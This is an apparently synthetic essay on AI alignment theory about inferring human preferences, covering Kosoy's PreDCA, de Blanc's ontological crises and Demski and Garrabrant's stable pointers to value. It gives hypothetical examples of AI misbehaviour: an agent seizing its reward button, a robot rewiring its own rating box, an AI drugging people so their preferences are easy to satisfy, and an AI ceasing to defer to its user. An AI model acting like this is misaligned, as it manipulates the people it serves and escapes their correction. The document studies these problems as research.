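However, the score rules out that last goal only by assuming competence, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must add. The assumption is sensible for ruling out goals that would mean a person fails at everything, but it works less well for ordinary mistakes. Suppose an investor turns down good bets because she gives losses twice the weight of gains. "Wants money" takes 50 bits to describe, and 1 random policy in 2^200 achieves that goal as well as she does. "Wants money, but losses count double" takes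 60 bits, and 1 random policy in 2^230 achieves that goal as well as she does. The scores are 200 − 50 = 150 and 230 − 60 = 170, so an observer using Kosoy's formula will favour the second goal by about a million to one. In general, a bias becomes part of the inferred goal whenever it takes fewer bits to describe than it adds to the first term.

The score is the same whether the investor really does hate losses that much or would be embarrassed to learn what her caution had cost her. Soto suggests that simpler utility functions will tend to capture a person's values and leave out her biases, because biases add complexity. This seems too optimistic, since a rule like "losses count double" is short and affects many choices.

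### Are usual states preferred states?

Friston's theory is unreliable as a theory of preference because a system may spend most of its time in a state it did not choose. On this theory, a system acts as if it preferred the states in which it is usually found, because those states have low surprise. A prisoner who spends 23 hours a day locked in his cell and one in the yard has a surprise of 0.04 nats in the cell and 3.18 in the yard. He would therefore count as preferring the cell, even if he would leave it as soon as the door was opened.

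A defender could answer that the relevant distribution is the one for human beings in general, who seldom live in cells. But then someone has to choose the population, and unusual ambitions, such as a strong desire to walk on the moon, become hard to represent because almost nobody has achieved them.

A better defence of the free energy principle's "preferences" is that living things work to return to their usual states, as when a cold animal shivers. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. The animal differs from the marble in that it can adapt when its behaviour starts to have different consequences. If its den becomes colder than the open air, it may learn to sleep outside, whereas the marble has no other way to reach its usual place. Kenton and colleagues test for this kind of adaptation, which is evidence of a preference. Unless a test like this is added, the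 free energy principle's "preferences" only summarise what the system usually does.

### When a goal's terms disappear

Suppose a robot's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The robot then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The robot has a better model, but its utility function applies only to the old model.

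An observer who infers someone else's preferences has the same problem even if the other person never changes her mind. That person may think in terms of friends and furniture while the observer's best theory is about quantum fields.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

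U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t), summed over old states t,

where φ is the translation. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second translation, from old states to new ones. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A computer searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

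The test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the search was as follows.

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
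| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which seems right. The result is less clear for a goal in the interior. If the agent had wanted to be in the third of the four cells, the fourth of the five new cells would get a utility of 1 and the middle one 0.496. De Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information, but an agent that starts in the middle of the five cells returns to the middle only 28 per cent of the time.

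De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and motors to stay the same, and the translation always produces some utility function, even when the old goal no longer makes sense. The LessWrong entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. De Blanc's translation would preserve her wish to please God in some form, perhaps as a wish to be in the situations she used to think pleased Him, even though she might prefer to drop it.

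One objection to de Blanc's set-up is that an agent with a fixed prior and a utility function over the same states never abandons its old model. It either builds its new physics out of the old states or becomes more and more confused. This is true of a standard Bayesian agent, for example, but the objection doesn't help an observer whose model differs from the agent's.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that people's values seem to belong entirely to high-level models of the world, so they can survive large changes in low-level ones. For example, learning that a table is mostly empty space does not make anyone want a different table. Demski and Garrabrant also want an account of what happens to values when the high-level model changes, as it does for the believer.

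In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) assign value to computations rather than translating physics directly into the terms of the goal. A direct translation would work like the bridge rules they wanted to avoid, and it would make some absurd hypotheses simple to state, such as that a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red. To define an agent that wants diamonds, a modeller chooses a theory in which diamonds have a definition, such as classical chemistry. A history full of diamonds then counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it in that theory. The agent can keep revising its theory of fundamental physics without changing what it values.

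The utility function also no longer depends on the agent's own actions and observations. This would make it easier to transfer a goal from a person with hands and eyes to an AI with different motors and sensors.

The modeller still has to choose the theory. A chemical definition of diamond and a quantum-mechanical one might agree in our universe and disagree in another, and Kosoy and Appel say that neither is the right one. Their approach can handle a theory that leaves some things open, but not yet one that involves chance. It is also unclear what happens when the theory is slightly wrong, because a universe that doesn't exactly obey our chemistry may not run its computations. For people, they imagine using a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, which someone would first have to extract.

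### Pointing at values without changing them

Defining the goal in terms of percepts, as AIXI's reward does, also avoids an ontological crisis. De Blanc objects that designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like, AIXI has a reason to seize the button.

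Daniel Dewey is credited with a way to keep an agent from tampering with the source of its own ratings, which is to change how it evaluates its plans. Suppose a box inside a robot rates bringing coffee at 5, and the robot could rewire the box to output 1,000. A robot that maximises the box's future output will rewire it, but one that uses the present box to rate the predicted result of each plan will not, because the present box rates a result with a rewired box and no coffee at 0.

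This protects a utility function that someone has already specified. If the robot has to learn its goal from people, it may be able to change the people. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a drug makes anyone who takes it care only about the drug. A robot that wants to satisfy human preferences could give people the drug and then satisfy their new preferences easily. Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem finding "stable pointers to value", which are ways of referring to what someone wants that give the agent no reason to tamper with her.

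Demski and Garrabrant cite work by Everitt and others on agents that learn how good a state is from feedback given in other states. This may be part of the answer, because people who have not taken the drug would help judge whether taking it is good. But people on the drug would also judge sobriety, so the agent would need a reason to trust one group more than the other.

PreDCA points to the user at one instant before the AI exists. This seems the cleanest solution to manipulation, but it makes the choice of instant very important.

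### Preferences that conflict or change

Some people's preferences fit no utility function. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. Every ranking of the drinks contradicts at least one of these choices. Three rankings contradict exactly one, and each puts a different drink first. An observer looking for the best fit therefore has a three-way tie, which watching him repeat the same choices will not break.

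Kosoy suggests that when an imperfect agent's utility function is ambiguous, an AI could settle the matter arbitrarily or by avoiding risks. An arbitrary choice is fine when the agent is choosing a drink, but harder to accept when a patient's choice of treatment depends on the order in which her doctor describes the options.

Demski and Garrabrant ask us to imagine helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may seem too irrational to have any goals, or may want something that makes sense only in its own understanding of the world. We could also make it seem to want almost anything by choosing which questions to ask. An AI much cleverer than its user might have the same trouble identifying the user's goals, and its choice of questions could likewise determine what the user seems to want.

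Perhaps the AI should aim for what the user would want after careful reflection. This would help with a smoker who is trying to quit, because she acts as if she wants cigarettes but would gladly lose that desire. Reflection might also resolve the man's cycle of choices between drinks, or at least show which of those choices he regards as a mistake.

But the result depends on how the reflection goes, since someone may reach different conclusions if she hears the same arguments in a different order. Endorsement alone is not enough either. A person on the drug could reflect for years and still approve of it, just as an agent following some bad decision rules would choose to keep them. The observer must therefore specify where reflection starts and which influences count as part of it, and these are normative assumptions too.

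One possible procedure is to simulate the person many times and let the copies divide a hard question into smaller ones, which keeps the person's own judgment involved at each step. Demski and Garrabrant attribute this procedure to Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, but warn that the copies might use the computing power to search a huge number of answers and choose one that only looks good.

Reflective preferences seem the better target when a person's present preferences conflict, but they are harder to infer because the observer needs to know how she would change her mind as well as what she wants now. A cautious helper could act when her present and reflective preferences agree, and ask her when they don't.

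### Objections to PreDCA

Soto lists conditions that PreDCA needs to work. The theory of agency must give common-sense answers in messy real situations, and serving the people alive today must leave room for moral progress. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* questions whether the second condition can be met. It accepts that users would want to leave many decisions to future generations, but argues that the users' preferences would still permanently affect the future. According to the critique, Kosoy thinks that some such lock-in is inevitable and wants to find the best kind. Kosoy's reply has some force, because a plan to let future people decide must also specify who they are and how they will decide.

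Another objection is that a being simulating the AI could adjust tiny details of the simulated physics to become causally closer to the AI than the user is. PreDCA would then pick the simulator as the user. Kosoy suggested counting everyone within a certain causal distance as a user. A critic replied that the simulator might then put itself inside that distance and the real user outside it.

Kosoy now hopes to prove that the AI and its user would reach compatible beliefs if they shared a universe, each could see what the other saw, and they started with similar priors. The AI would then take a simulation seriously only if the user should too. But she is unsure whether the theorem would also require them to have similar utility functions. If so, the argument might be circular, since the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user.

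A critic also worried that a practical AI would use shortcuts to update its hypotheses, and that something with its own goals could develop inside those shortcuts. Kosoy answers that the AI should use an algorithm proven to reach the right hypothesis. Nobody has yet found such an algorithm for physicalist agents.

Kosoy lists as a weakness that the AI would stop deferring to its user once it was confident it had identified the user and her goal. This weakness matters more if the AI is likely to mistake biases for preferences, because the investor in the earlier example could not correct the mistake by objecting. Better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning might reduce the danger.

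A reviewer of Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, guesses that, given enough time, some version of the proposal could lead to an AI that provably serves its user's values, under assumptions about human psychology. Those assumptions would have to include an account of which human choices are mistakes.
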